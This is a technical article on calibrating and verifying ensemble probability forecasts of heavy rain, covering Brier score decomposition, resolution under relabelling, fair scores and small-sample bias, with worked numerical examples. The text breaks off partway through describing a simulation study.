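# Reliability and resolution of heavy-rain probability forecasts, and what small verification samples can show

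## How rain probabilities are made and scored

A probability forecast of heavy rain gives the chance that rainfall at a place will exceed a chosen threshold within a stated period, such as the chance of more than 15 mm in six hours. Weather services obtain these chances from an ensemble, a set of model runs for the same period that differ slightly in their starting data or configuration. The raw probability is the share of runs in which rainfall exceeds the threshold. Raw probabilities tend to have systematic errors, so many services adjust them using past forecasts and observations, a step called calibration or post-processing.

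After good calibration, rain should exceed the threshold on about 20% of the days given a 20% forecast. A forecaster could meet this requirement almost perfectly by giving the long-run average probability every day, but the forecast would not distinguish dangerous days from safe ones. Correcting the probabilities without blurring the differences between days is harder, and calibration may not achieve it. At thresholds high enough to matter for flooding, a year of data may contain only a few events, so it is not obvious how to tell whether the correction worked.

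### Counting ensemble members

In the ensemble of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), each run, or member, starts from slightly perturbed data and then evolves a little differently from the rest. According to ECMWF's *Forecaster User Guide*, the variation among members gives an indication of how predictable the atmosphere is. Turning members into a probability is a matter of counting. If m out of M members exceed the threshold, the raw probability is

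p = m / M

The rainfall chart in ECMWF's *Probabilities* (2025) weights 50 ensemble members equally, so if 17 exceed the threshold, the probability is 34%. The calculation is the same for any type of model. ECMWF put a machine-learned ensemble of 51 forecasts into operation alongside its physics-based one on 1 July 2025 (ECMWF, 2025), and a second version followed on 12 May 2026 (ECMWF, 2026).

Counting the members of a 50-member ensemble gives probabilities only in steps of 2%. An event that no member forecasts can still have a probability above zero, and ECMWF's *Consideration of Probability* mentions 1–2% as a value that forecasters could assign in that case. The steps matter little for ordinary rain, but for an event that happens on one day in a hundred, a single member raises the raw probability from zero to twice the long-run chance.

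A probability also means little unless the forecaster specifies the place and period as well as the amount. In an ECMWF example of the effect of area, the risk of more than 40 mm in a day is 10% at Brussels Airport but 70% somewhere in Belgium. The threshold may be the amount at which a user has to act, as ECMWF's *Basic ensemble Products* suggests, or it may come from a standard list. For example, the Japan Meteorological Agency's *Mandatory and highly recommended global EPS products to be made available* lists thresholds of 1, 5, 10, 25, 50 and 100 mm in 24 hours.

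### Why rain is awkward, and what calibration does

Ensemble members share the structural faults of the model that produces them, and they usually fail to cover the full uncertainty of the forecast. Scheuerer (2013), in *Probabilistic Quantitative Precipitation Forecasting Using Ensemble Model Output Statistics*, gives this as the reason statistical correction has become a routine part of ensemble forecasting. The fault often shows in the raw probabilities, where ECMWF notes that low values are often too low and high values too high.

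A bell curve around a corrected forecast often describes the range of possible temperatures fairly well, but it does not fit rain. Rainfall cannot be negative, it is exactly zero on many days, and the amounts above zero are mostly small, with a long tail of larger ones. Some statisticians get a better fit by raising the rainfall amount to a power, typically between 0.25 and 0.5. Scheuerer objects that this distorts the scale, exaggerating the ensemble's spread at low amounts and shrinking it at high ones, which is a drawback when forecasting heavy rain.

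Rain is also hard to locate. A model that moves a front too slowly may forecast the right amount of rain in the wrong place, and the location of thunderstorms that form locally is even harder to predict. The probability alone doesn't show the source of the uncertainty. A 25% chance of more than 5 mm in a day can reflect either scattered showers or uncertainty about when a rain band will arrive.

Scheuerer's own calibration method replaces the ensemble members with a smooth probability curve for the possible rainfall amounts. The curve comes from the generalized extreme value family, which can have a long upper tail, and the method assigns all the probability below zero to exactly zero. The ensemble's average and its share of dry members set the position of the curve, and the typical difference between members sets its width. A training sample of recent forecasts paired with rain-gauge readings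 determines how much weight each of these gets. A forecaster can then read the chance of exceeding any threshold from the curve. Other families also work. Gross and Möller (2024), in *The zero degree of freedom non-central chi squared distribution for ensemble postprocessing*, use one that already includes a lump of probability at zero.

A training sample contains many days with 1 mm of rain and very few with 50 mm, so the probability of exceeding 50 mm depends heavily on the shape the statistician assumed for the tail of the distribution. The gains from statistical correction can also be small for lighter rain. *Improving medium-range ensemble weather forecasts with hierarchical ensemble transformers* (2023) compared two correction methods on global forecasts and found only a limited benefit for rain, in contrast to temperature. One of the two improved skill by about 1% for most lead times,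 and skill was higher for exceeding 1 mm than for exceeding 10 mm.

### The Brier score and its three parts

A forecast of 20% is neither right nor wrong, whether it rains or stays dry. Judging such forecasts takes a large number of them, as Ebert (2007), in *Verification of Probability Forecasts*, stresses, and a way of adding up the errors. The usual one is the score that Glenn Brier proposed in 1950, the mean squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome:

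BS = (1/N) Σ (pₜ − yₜ)²

Here N is the number of forecasts, pₜ is the probability on occasion t, and yₜ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. The score ranges from 0 (perfect) to 1 (worst). A 20% forecast adds 0.04 to the sum on a day without the event and 0.64 on a day with it.

Whether a given Brier score is good depends on what a lazy forecaster could have achieved. Write b for the base rate, the long-run frequency of the event. Someone who forecasts b every day has a squared error of (1 − b)² on a fraction b of days and b² on the rest, which averages out at b(1 − b). The Brier skill score measures the proportional improvement over a reference forecast of this kind:

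BSS = 1 − BS / BS_ref

A perfect forecast has a skill score of 1, one that merely equals the reference has 0, and a worse one is negative.

In 1973 the meteorologist Allan Murphy showed that the Brier score splits into three terms. The calculation sorts the days into classes by the probability forecast. Class k contains nₖ days, all with the same forecast Pₖ, and the event happened on a fraction fₖ of them. Then

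BS = REL − RES + UNC

REL = Σ (nₖ/N) (Pₖ − fₖ)²

RES = Σ (nₖ/N) (fₖ − b)²

UNC = b(1 − b)

where b is the base rate in the sample itself. REL, the reliability term, is the average squared gap between what the forecaster said and how often the event then occurred, so small is good. RES, or resolution, is the average squared gap between the frequency in each class and the overall frequency. It is large when the forecasts sort the days into groups with really different risks. UNC, the uncertainty, depends on the weather alone.

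In *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition*, Siegert interprets UNC as the Brier score of always forecasting the base rate, REL as the improvement from replacing each issued probability with the frequency that followed it, and RES as how much the forecast, after that replacement, improves on the base-rate forecast. With the sample base rate as the reference, the skill score is (RES − REL)/UNC, so a forecast has positive skill only if its resolution exceeds its unreliability.

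The three terms add up exactly to the Brier score only when every day in a class had the same forecast. In practice, verifiers often group forecasts into bins, such as 10% to 20%. For seasonal forecasts of sea temperature, Stephenson, Coelho and Jolliffe found in *Two Extra Components in the Brier Score Decomposition* that with few bins the three terms could total as much as 25% more than the true Brier score. Adding two terms for the variation within bins removes the difference.

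### An example with 1,000 days

Suppose heavy rain falls on 50 days out of 1,000, a base rate of 0.05, and the forecaster only ever issues three probabilities.

| Forecast | Days | Events | Observed frequency | Part of REL | Part of RES |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 800 | 8 | 0.01 | 0.000080 | 0.001280 |
| 0.2 | 150 | 18 | 0.12 | 0.000960 | 0.000735 |
| 0.6 | 50 | 24 | 0.48 | 0.000720 | 0.009245 |
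| All | 1,000 | 50 | 0.05 | 0.00176 | 0.01126 |

For the top class, the part of REL is 0.05 × (0.6 − 0.48)² and the part of RES is 0.05 × (0.48 − 0.05)². The uncertainty is 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.0475. So

BS = 0.00176 − 0.01126 + 0.0475 = 0.0380

BSS = 1 − 0.0380/0.0475 = 0.20

Adding up the squared errors directly gives the same result. The 800 days contribute 8, because eight events occurred when the forecast was zero. The 150 days contribute 16.8 and the 50 days contribute 13.2, for a total of 38. Dividing by 1,000 days gives 0.038.

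This forecaster's probabilities imply 60 events, but only 50 occurred, and both of the non-zero forecasts were too high. The forecasts still separate the days well, since the event was 48 times as frequent in the top class as in the bottom one. The top class supplies 82% of the resolution but contains only 5% of the days and 24 events, which is why the sampling errors of these scores matter so much for heavy rain.

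### The reliability diagram

Verifiers usually draw the same information as a graph, with the forecast probability along the bottom, the observed frequency up the side, and one point per class. If the forecasts are perfectly reliable, every point lies on the diagonal. Points fall below the diagonal where the probabilities were too high and above it where they were too low. If the points form a flat line at the base rate, the forecasts have no resolution, because the event was equally common whatever the forecast.

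The "no skill" line runs halfway between the flat line and the diagonal. A class adds to the skill score when its observed frequency is closer to the forecast than to the base rate, because its contribution to RES then exceeds its contribution to REL. In the example, the 0.2 class narrowly fails this test because its observed frequency of 0.12 is 0.08 from the forecast and 0.07 from the base rate. Those 150 days therefore lower the skill score slightly, even though their observed frequency was more than twice the base rate.

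Ebert's slides include real one-day-ahead forecasts of the probability of any rain in the Finnish city of Tampere in 2003. According to the data set's documentation page, *pop*, they came from the Finnish Meteorological Institute. Of 346 days with usable data, 81 were wet, but the forecast probabilities add up to about 127. Every class except 0% lies below the diagonal, meaning that rain fell less often than forecast. For example, only 16 of the 34 days with a 70% forecast were wet. The curve rises, as it should, up to 50%, where 8 of 22 days were wet, then dips at 60%, where 6 of 22 were. That is a difference of two wet days, too few to support any conclusion about the dip.

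Services with more data can put more forecasts in each probability class. The typical diagram in the Met Office's *Reliability and sharpness diagrams* pools every model grid point over North America for 16 years, though neighbouring points on the same day are far from independent.

### Sharpness is a different thing from resolution

Most reliability diagrams include a small histogram of how often each probability was forecast. It shows sharpness, which is how far the forecasts lie from the base rate. Resolution also depends on the observations, but *Ensemble Verification I* (Leutbecher, 2024) lists sharpness as a property of the forecast only.

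Sharpness and resolution are easy to confuse because forecasts far from the base rate look informative. In the 1,000-day example, sharpness, measured as the mean squared distance of the forecasts from the base rate, is 0.0205. If a second forecaster issues 0, 0.2 and 0.6 as often as the first did but assigns them to days at random, the sharpness is still 0.0205. In the long run, however, the event follows each forecast 5% of the time, so the resolution is zero and the unreliability is 0.0205. The Brier score rises to 0.068 and the skill score drops to −0.43.

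Calibration often makes forecasts less sharp because it pulls exaggerated probabilities back towards the base rate. A narrower histogram after calibration therefore does not show that the forecasts have become worse at separating days with heavy rain from days without it. They have become worse at this only if resolution also fell, and under some conditions calibration leaves resolution unchanged.

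### Why raw scores at different thresholds do not compare

The Tampere data also cover heavier rain. In CAWCR's *POP IDL code*, the program behind an Australian verification site's worked example, any rain means more than 0.2 mm in a day and the top category starts at 4.5 mm, which is heavy only by the standards of the exercise. The results from CAWCR for forecasts one and two days ahead are these:

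| Forecast | Brier score | REL | RES | UNC | Brier skill score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any rain, 24 h | 0.144 | 0.025 | 0.060 | 0.179 | 0.194 |
| Heavy rain, 24 h | 0.037 | 0.003 | 0.020 | 0.054 | 0.312 |
| Any rain, 48 h | 0.178 | 0.027 | 0.036 | 0.187 | 0.047 |
| Heavy rain, 48 h | 0.044 | 0.003 | 0.011 | 0.052 | 0.146 |

The Brier score, for which lower is better, was about a quarter as large for one-day forecasts of heavy rain as for one-day forecasts of any rain. Nearly all of that difference comes from the uncertainty term, which drops from 0.179 to 0.054 because heavy rain was rarer. Always forecasting the base rate would have scored 0.054 on heavy rain, far better than the 0.144 that the actual one-day forecasts scored on any rain. The two-day forecasts of heavy rain also had a lower Brier score than the one-day forecasts of any rain (0.044 against 0.144), but they had less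 skill (0.146 against 0.194).

The effect gets stronger as the threshold rises. With a base rate of one day in ten, UNC is 0.09; with one in a hundred, it is 0.0099. At one in a thousand, a forecaster who always says "no chance" gets a Brier score of 0.001. JWGFVR's *Forecast verification*, the guide from the World Meteorological Organization's verification group, cautions that good Brier scores are easy to get for rare events without real skill. REL and RES shrink along with UNC, so comparing thresholds requires dividing them by UNC too. At Tampere, one day ahead, RES/UNC was 0.34 for any rain and 0.37 for heavy rain, while REL/UNC was 0.14 and 0.06. About two-thirds of the gain in skill from any rain to heavy rain came from better reliability, and the rest from better resolution.

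The skill score removes the effect of the base rate but depends on the choice of reference. According to a comment in the CAWCR code, a whole year's average may be the wrong reference where rain has a strong seasonal cycle. Siegert argues more generally that a weak reference makes a forecast look more valuable than it is. A more basic weakness of the 0.312 figure is that it is based on only 20 heavy-rain days out of 346, all from one city in one year. These counts correspond to an uncertainty of 0.05446, the unrounded value on Ebert's slides.

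## Theory: when calibration leaves resolution unchanged

A correction leaves the resolution of a set of forecasts unchanged if it never gives two different probabilities the same new value. The resolution term, RES = Σ (nₖ/N) (fₖ − b)², does not contain the forecast probability Pₖ, which only determines which days go into the same class. Such a correction keeps the same days together, so the class sizes nₖ, the observed frequencies fₖ and the base rate b do not change. REL does contain Pₖ, and it drops to zero if the new value for each class is fₖ.

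Foster and Hart (2022), in *Calibeating*, treat forecasting as two separate tasks, sorting the days into bins and choosing a label for each bin. In their example it rains on every odd day. A forecaster who gives 75% on odd days and 25% on even ones has sorted the days perfectly but mislabelled both bins. REL is 1/16, and changing the labels to 100% and 0% reduces it to zero. Resolution does not depend on the labels, so a forecaster who gave 25% on the wet days and 75% on the dry ones would have the same resolution, although the correction would then have to change 25% to 100% and 75% to 0%.

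The law of total variance leads to the same conclusion. The variance of the outcome, 1 or 0, is UNC, which is the sum of the variation among days in the same class and the variation in frequency between classes. Hebling Vieira (2026), in *An intuitive rearranging of the Yates covariance decomposition for probabilistic verification*, identifies the variation between classes as the resolution.

### Relabelling the 1,000 days

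In the 1,000-day example, the forecaster issued probabilities of 0, 0.2 and 0.6, and heavy rain followed 1%, 12% and 48% of those forecasts, respectively. Relabelling the forecasts as 0.01, 0.12 and 0.48 reduces REL from 0.00176 to 0. The Brier score falls from 0.0380 to 0.03624 and the skill score rises from 0.20 to 0.237, while RES stays at 0.01126. Sharpness falls by almost half, from 0.0205 to 0.01126, and now equals RES, as it does for any perfectly reliable forecasts.

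This correction uses frequencies that are known only after the 1,000 days. Foster and Hart show that a forecaster can approach the same result in real time by replacing each forecast with the frequency of the event on earlier days that had the same forecast. For any sequence of weather, the Brier score then exceeds UNC − RES by at most K(ln N + 1)/N, where K is the number of different forecasts. With three forecasts and 1,000 days, this bound is 0.024, more than ten times the possible gain of 0.00176. The bound falls below that gain only after about 18,500 days, or 50 years.

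The bound covers the worst case. If the days are independent and the true risks are 1%, 12% and 48%, the expected score over the first 1,000 days is 0.0380, the same as with no correction, because errors made while learning the labels cancel the whole gain. So even the simplest calibration needs a training sample of some length, although it cannot reduce resolution.

### Merging and splitting classes

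Resolution falls when a correction gives the same probability to days that had different risks and different forecasts. Suppose the calibration issues 0.21 on all 200 days that used to have 0.2 or 0.6. Heavy rain fell on 42 of them, so the new forecast is perfectly reliable. But now

RES = 0.8 × (0.01 − 0.05)² + 0.2 × (0.21 − 0.05)² = 0.0064

and the Brier score is 0.0411, worse than before the calibration. Every point on the reliability diagram would lie exactly on the diagonal.

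In general, merging classes j and k lowers RES by

nⱼnₖ / (N(nⱼ + nₖ)) × (fⱼ − fₖ)²

so merging two classes with the same observed frequency costs nothing. The formula also gives the gain from splitting a class. Suppose that new information, perhaps about humidity, divides the 150 middle days into 100 days with 5 events and 50 days with 13. RES rises by 0.00147 to 0.01273. No relabelling of the old forecasts could have achieved this, because they were identical on all 150 days.

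| Forecasts | REL | RES | Brier score | Skill score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As issued: 0, 0.2, 0.6 | 0.00176 | 0.01126 | 0.03800 | 0.200 |
| Relabelled: 0.01, 0.12, 0.48 | 0 | 0.01126 | 0.03624 | 0.237 |
| Upper classes merged: 0.01, 0.21 | 0 | 0.00640 | 0.04110 | 0.135 |
| Middle class split: 0.01, 0.05, 0.26, 0.48 | 0 | 0.01273 | 0.03477 | 0.268 |

Splitting a class at random would also tend to raise RES a little, because estimates of RES from a finite sample are biased upwards. In the extreme case, where every day has a different forecast, each class frequency is 0 or 1 and RES equals UNC, however good or bad the forecasts are.

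### Where real calibrations fall

Zhu and Ebert, in a note on the CAWCR site, state as a rule that statistical correction can in principle always fix reliability, but that making forecasts match the observed frequencies cannot improve resolution. The rule is right when calibration only relabels the forecasts, but many calibrations do either more or less than that.

A regression at one location with one predictor is the clearest case of pure relabelling. Mason (2012), in *Do statistical models trade resolution for reliability?*, examined this case for a forecast and an observation that jointly follow a normal distribution. Mason introduced errors of the size expected from a training sample of 30, first in the mean and then in the correlation. The Brier skill score fell both times, entirely because reliability worsened. Resolution did not change because a higher model forecast still gave a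 higher probability, even with the wrong coefficients. Only a fitted slope of zero would destroy the resolution, since every day would then get the same probability. Mason's event was an above-average value, and rain is far from normally distributed, but the argument requires only a one-to-one relation between the model forecast and the probability.

Calibrations of rain forecasts often start from the members' rainfall amounts instead of the raw probability. Suppose a calibration uses only the ensemble mean, and the threshold is 15 mm. If all 20 members give 10 mm on one day, and ten give nothing and ten give 20 mm on another, the raw probabilities are 0 and 50%. The mean is 10 mm on both days, so the calibrated probability is the same. The calibration can also distinguish a day when every member gives 1 mm from a day when every member gives 14 mm, although the raw probability is zero on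 both. It is a one-to-one relabelling of the ensemble mean, but it sorts the days differently from the raw probability, so its resolution can be higher or lower.

Scheuerer's method has extra terms for dry members and for the differences between members, so it can give the two 10 mm days different probabilities. But the fitted weights now help determine which days get the high probabilities, so an error in them can lower RES as well as raise REL. With a single predictor, a fitting error could not lower RES.

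Smoothing replaces the probability at each place with an average over its surroundings. This can blur a well-placed band of heavy rain into the drier area around it. But models often misplace rain, so the neighbouring grid points may also add information. Experiments, such as a one-year German study of six-hour rain, can test which effect is larger.

A correction fitted separately at each station can raise RES in the pooled data even if it only relabels the forecasts within each station. Suppose heavy rain follows a raw forecast of 20% on 30% of days at a mountain station and on 10% of days at a valley station. Separate corrections split these days into classes with frequencies of 0.3 and 0.1, which raises the pooled RES even though neither station's forecasts separate its wet days from its dry days any better than before.

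Adding a predictor is most similar to splitting the 150 middle days. It can raise resolution at a single station, but only if the predictor contains information that the ensemble's rainfall forecasts lack and the training sample is large enough to estimate its effect.

### The same result for other scores

A score is proper if no forecast has a better expected score than the true probability, and strictly proper if every other forecast has a worse one. Bröcker (2008), in *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores*, showed that every strictly proper score can be decomposed into the same three terms as the Brier score, including resolution.

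Let s(p, q) be the expected score of the forecast p when the true probability is q, with low scores being good. Two further quantities follow from it:

e(q) = s(q, q), the expected score of a perfect probability

d(p, q) = s(p, q) − s(q, q), the penalty for saying p instead of q

For the Brier score, e(q) is q(1 − q) and d(p, q) is (p − q)². Now let π be the frequency of the event on days with forecast p, which is fₖ in the earlier notation. The expected score on those days is s(p, π), or e(π) + d(p, π). The average of π over all days is the base rate b, and s is linear in its second argument, so s(b, π) averages out at e(b). The average of e(π) is therefore e(b) minus the average of d(b, π), and

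expected score = e(b) − E[d(b, π)] + E[d(p, π)]

where E stands for the average over all forecasts. The terms are the uncertainty, the resolution and the reliability. The resolution term contains only b and π, so one-to-one relabelling leaves it unchanged for any strictly proper score.

The size of the terms depends on the score. The logarithmic score is minus the logarithm of the probability given to the outcome that occurred. The forecaster in the 1,000-day example has an infinitely bad logarithmic score, because eight events happened on days with a forecast of zero. After relabelling, the score is 0.134 in natural logarithms, against 0.199 for always forecasting the base rate. Resolution equals 32% of the uncertainty under the logarithmic score and 24% under the Brier score.

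Bröcker links resolution to an older idea, sufficiency, which the statisticians DeGroot and Fienberg had applied to forecasts in 1982. Forecast A is sufficient for forecast B if someone who sees only A, and perhaps a random number, could produce an imitation of B with the same statistical relation to the weather. The resolution of B is then

RES(B) = RES(A) − E[d(π_B, π_A)]

and cannot exceed that of A. The three-class forecast is sufficient for the merged one, since anyone who has it can say 0.21 on the upper two classes. The last term is 0.15 × (0.21 − 0.12)² + 0.05 × (0.21 − 0.48)² = 0.00486, exactly the resolution lost in the merger. With a one-to-one relabelling, each version is sufficient for the other, so their resolutions have to be equal.

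If forecasts are unreliable, sufficiency does not determine which has the better total score. As issued, the three-class forecast has a Brier score of 0.0380, better than the merged forecast's 0.0411. If the forecaster had labelled the same three classes 0, 0.3 and 0.9, the resolution would have been the same, but the Brier score would have been 0.0500, worse than always forecasting the base rate.

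If neither forecast is sufficient for the other, the ranking can depend on the score even when both are perfectly reliable. Foster and Hart (2026), in *Proper Calibeating*, give an example in which the event happens in five of ten periods. One forecaster says 20% five times and 80% five times. The other says 50% six times and is certain, and right, the other four times. The second forecaster has the better Brier score, 0.15 against 0.16 (Foster and Hart's figures are double these because they count the errors for both outcomes). The first is slightly better by the spherical score, which is also proper, with 0.1754 against 0.1757. Reversals matter in practice because every decision based on a forecast implies its own proper score, so two users with different costs could rightly prefer different forecasts.

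### How bins can seem to change resolution

The invariance of RES holds when each class contains a single forecast value. Stephenson and colleagues worked out what happens when verifiers group different values into bins. Within a bin, the mean squared error equals the square of the mean error plus the variance of the error. The error is the forecast p minus the outcome y, so for bin k

mean of (p − y)² = (p̄ₖ − fₖ)² + var(y) + var(p) − 2 cov(p, y)

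where p̄ₖ is the average forecast in the bin. Averaging over the bins, weighted by their number of days, turns the first term into REL and the second into UNC − RES. Two terms are left over, the within-bin variance of the forecasts (WBV) and twice their within-bin covariance with the outcomes (WBC):

BS = REL − RES + UNC + WBV − WBC

If a verifier puts the original forecasts of 0.2 and 0.6 into one bin, REL is 0.0017 and RES is 0.0064, and the usual three terms give a Brier score of 0.0428 instead of the true 0.0380. Adding the WBV of 0.0060 and subtracting the WBC of 0.0108 corrects the difference. Stephenson and colleagues propose a generalized resolution, RES − WBV + WBC, which depends less on bin width. In this example it is 0.0112, close to the unbinned 0.01126.

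Binning can also make calibration appear to reduce resolution when it doesn't. With five equal bins, the original forecasts of 0, 0.2 and 0.6 fall into three different bins, if 0.2 counts as the start of the second. After relabelling, 0.01 and 0.12 share the lowest bin. The binned RES drops from 0.01126 to 0.0097, an apparent loss of 14%, although the forecasts separate the days exactly as before. Generalized resolution is 0.01126 before and after relabelling. The problem is likely to be worse for rare events, since nearly all the probabilities lie near zero.

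Bins are almost always needed after calibration, because a smooth probability curve gives almost every day its own value, and without bins this drives RES towards UNC. Some users also receive only binned forecasts. An ECMWF seasonal system, for instance, issued its temperature probabilities in seven categories. For those users, binning does lose resolution, and the difference between generalized and ordinary resolution measures how much.

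### What the number of members allows

An ensemble of 20 members can produce only 21 raw probabilities, and the smallest above zero is 5%. Relabelling might change 5% to 3% and 0% to 1%, but all the days on which no member exceeds the threshold still get the same probability.

Counting members also adds noise. If each of M members independently has a chance q of exceeding the threshold, the share that exceeds it has mean q and variance q(1 − q)/M. The expected Brier score is worse by the average of this variance, according to a formula in *On the effect of ensemble size on the discrete and continuous ranked probability scores* (Ferro, Richardson and Weigel, 2008).

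An ideal ensemble for the 1,000 days would have members that exceed the threshold with the true chances of 1%, 12% and 48%. Its expected Brier score is 0.03624 with unlimited members and 0.0381 with 20, an increase about as large as the one caused by the original forecaster's wrong labels. A binomial calculation shows that about 0.0008 of the increase is worse reliability and about 0.0010 is lost resolution. Relabelling the member counts can remove only the 0.0008. A calibration can recover lost resolution only by using the members' rainfall amounts or other information.

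A small ensemble is therefore at a disadvantage against a large one even if its model is just as good. The fair Brier score adjusts for this. When m of the M members exceed the threshold, the score for that day is

(m/M − y)² − m(M − m) / (M²(M − 1))

The second term is an unbiased estimate of the counting noise, so the average fair score estimates the score the ensemble would get with unlimited members. Ferro's *Fair scores for ensemble forecasts* defines a score as fair if its expected value is best when the members and the observation come from the same distribution.

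The ordinary Brier score fails this test, most clearly for rare events. When the chance of an event is below 1/(M + 1), an ensemble that never produces the event gets a better expected score than one whose M members each have exactly the right chance of producing it. With 20 members, this applies to any risk below 4.8%. The fair score gives no penalty when a single member wrongly exceeds the threshold on a dry day. Ferro explains that any penalty in that case would create an incentive to avoid forecasting rare events at all.

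The documentation for scores, a Python verification package, shows how large the effect can be in a simulation of 10,000 forecasts of an event with a 50% chance. One ensemble has two members, each predicting the event with the correct 50% chance, and the other has 20 members, each predicting it with a 40% chance. The ordinary Brier score is 0.378 for the correct ensemble and 0.272 for the biased one. The fair scores are 0.253 and 0.260, which correctly ranks the unbiased ensemble as better. The difference between ordinary and fair scores may be much smaller for real forecasts. For two seasonal rain forecasts that Ferro discusses, the fair scores were typically about 5% lower than the ordinary ones and usually ranked the systems the same way.

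Researchers disagree about when to make the adjustment. Delefosse, Charantonis and Béréziat (2026), in *Super-Resolving Coarse-Resolution Weather Forecasts With Flow Matching*, used fair scores to compare their machine-learned ensemble with ECMWF's. *GenCast* (2023), which describes another machine-learned ensemble, scores the finite ensemble without adjustment. The documentation for a second Python package, scoringrules' *Ensemble forecasts*, gives a reason for this choice, which is that people have to make decisions from the members they have. Both positions are reasonable because the fair score is better for comparing models and the ordinary score is better for judging the probabilities users receive.

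The fair score also assumes that the members are independent, or at least uncorrelated, draws. If they are correlated, the size of the adjustment must change, and Ferro shows that estimating the correlation from the ensemble under test makes the score unfair again. Calibration can create such dependence by adjusting each member using the others. *Ensemble-size-dependence of deep-learning post-processing methods that minimize an (un)fair score* (2026) gives the same warning about the continuous ranked probability score, which adds up Brier scores over all thresholds.

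A calibration that issues one probability from a smooth curve has no ensemble members to adjust for, so the ordinary Brier score is appropriate. If the raw ensemble is also given the ordinary score, part of the calibration's advantage comes from removing the noise of counting a limited number of members. This helps anyone who would otherwise use the raw probabilities, but it does not show that the calibration corrected a fault in the weather model.

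## Sampling theory and simulation: what few events do to the scores

A verification sample with few days gives noisy observed frequencies, just as an ensemble with few members gives noisy probabilities. The noise in the frequencies affects the scores of every forecast, even a perfectly calibrated one. Its size is easy to calculate if the days are independent, but wet days tend to come in runs, so the actual uncertainty is usually larger than calculated.

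### Why a reliable forecast has a REL above zero

Suppose a forecaster says 48% on 50 days, and the true risk each day is 48%. The expected number of events is 24, with a standard deviation of 3.5, so 20 or 28 events would not be unusual. In either case, the observed frequency differs from the forecast by 8 percentage points. REL squares this gap, so gaps in opposite directions cannot cancel, and the average REL over many such samples is above zero.

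Write πₖ for the true long-run frequency of the event in class k, which the observed frequency fₖ only estimates. The variance of fₖ is πₖ(1 − πₖ)/nₖ, so

average of (Pₖ − fₖ)² = (Pₖ − πₖ)² + πₖ(1 − πₖ)/nₖ

The first part is real unreliability and the second is noise. REL multiplies each squared gap by nₖ/N, which cancels the nₖ in the noise. On average, REL is therefore too high by

V = (1/N) Σ πₖ(1 − πₖ)

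A class adds the same amount to V whether it contains ten days or a thousand. V therefore grows with the number of classes, and classes with a true frequency near 50% add the most.

RES is also too high by V, because noise spreads the class frequencies further from the base rate. But the sample base rate b moves with the class frequencies, which takes back an amount UNC/N. The approximate biases are

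REL: + V

RES: + V − UNC/N

UNC: − UNC/N

The biases cancel in the sum REL − RES + UNC, so the Brier score is right on average. V is usually larger than UNC/N, but if a forecaster separated wet days from dry ones perfectly, every class would have a true frequency of 0 or 1. V would then be zero, and RES would come out slightly too low.

Suppose the observed frequencies in the 1,000-day example (1%, 12% and 48%) are the true ones. The sum of π(1 − π) is then 0.365, so V is 0.00037. REL would average 0.00037 even if the forecaster had issued exactly those three probabilities. The 48% class contributes 68% of V. With one year of data, V would be 0.0010.

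Using different numbers of classes before and after calibration can distort the comparison. If a perfectly reliable 20-member ensemble uses all 21 of its possible probabilities over 1,000 days, V is 0.0033. With ten evenly spaced classes, it is 0.0017. Scoring the raw ensemble in 21 classes and the calibrated forecasts in ten would therefore, on average, show about 0.0017 less resolution after calibration, purely because of the classes. The total resolution in the 1,000-day example is only 0.0113.

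We can use the same reasoning to test whether new information has really raised resolution. Splitting the 150 middle days at random would raise RES by about 0.00011 on average. The split by humidity raised it by 0.00147, about 14 times as much, and a random split would raise it at least that much only about once in 5,000 attempts.

### Correcting the bias

Ferro and Fricker (2012), in *A bias-corrected decomposition of the Brier score*, proposed a version of the three terms with smaller biases. In the notation used so far, it is

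C = (1/N) Σ nₖ fₖ(1 − fₖ) / (nₖ − 1)

REL′ = REL − C

RES′ = RES − C + UNC/(N − 1)

UNC′ = UNC + UNC/(N − 1)

C estimates V from the sample. It includes the factor nₖ/(nₖ − 1) because fₖ(1 − fₖ) is slightly too small on average. For the 1,000 days, C is 0.00037.

| Term | As calculated | Corrected | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| REL | 0.00176 | 0.00139 | −21% |
| RES | 0.01126 | 0.01094 | −3% |
| UNC | 0.04750 | 0.04755 | +0.1% |
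| Brier score | 0.0380 | 0.0380 | none |

Chance alone would produce about a fifth of this forecaster's apparent unreliability. Correcting for this reduces the possible gain from relabelling the forecasts from 0.00176 to 0.00139. More generally, Bröcker pointed out in *Estimating reliability and resolution of probability forecasts* (2011) that the uncorrected terms give too optimistic an estimate of the score that recalibration could achieve. The error matters most when REL is small, as it should be after good calibration, because most or all of the remaining REL may then be noise.

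Ferro and Fricker also proved that no decomposition can be completely unbiased. When a class contains a single day, any statistic calculated from it has one value if the event happened and another if it did not, so the statistic's average is a straight-line function of the event's probability, π. The noise term π(1 − π) is curved, so no such statistic can match it on average for every π.

No finite sample, however large, allows an exactly unbiased estimate of REL or RES. Let u be the probability that a day falls in class k and has the event, and v the probability that it falls in class k without the event. The true REL and RES both contain the ratio u²/(u + v), which is not a polynomial. The expected value of any statistic computed from N independent days is a polynomial in such probabilities, so it cannot equal either score for all values of u and v.

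The remaining bias in REL′ comes from classes with a single day, where nₖ − 1 is zero and the formula gives no correction. The Barcelona Supercomputing Center's program *Compute Brier score and its decomposition and Brier skill score* leaves these classes out of C. For heavy rain, the single-day classes are likely to be the ones with the highest probabilities, since those forecasts are the rarest.

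A corrected term can also be negative, which is impossible for the true value. The BSC program then sets it to zero and raises the other term by the same amount, which keeps the Brier score the same. If REL′ is −0.0002, for example, RES′ rises by 0.0002, and a reader could mistake this for better resolution. Siegert (2013), in *Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition*, suggests applying only as much of the correction as keeps all three terms within their possible ranges.

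Correction is especially useful when there are many bins. *Verified Uncertainty Calibration* (2019), a machine-learning paper on a quantity equivalent to REL, reports that the sample needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to the number of bins without correction, but only in proportion to the square root of that number with correction. Going from 10 bins to 40 would then require four times as many forecasts without correction, but only twice as many with it.

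### A simulation with known true values

Removing the bias leaves the random error, which is usually the larger problem. Siegert measured both the bias and the random error in a simulation where the true values are known. The event's probability on each occasion is 5%, 15%, 25%, 35%, 45% or 55%, all equally likely. The forecaster gives the correct probability, except that it forecasts 100% when the correct probability is 55%. The true REL is 0.0338 and the true RES is 0.0292, so this forecaster does slightly worse than always forecasting the base rate. Siegert drew 250 forecasts with their outcomes, calculated the terms, and repeated the experiment 100 times.

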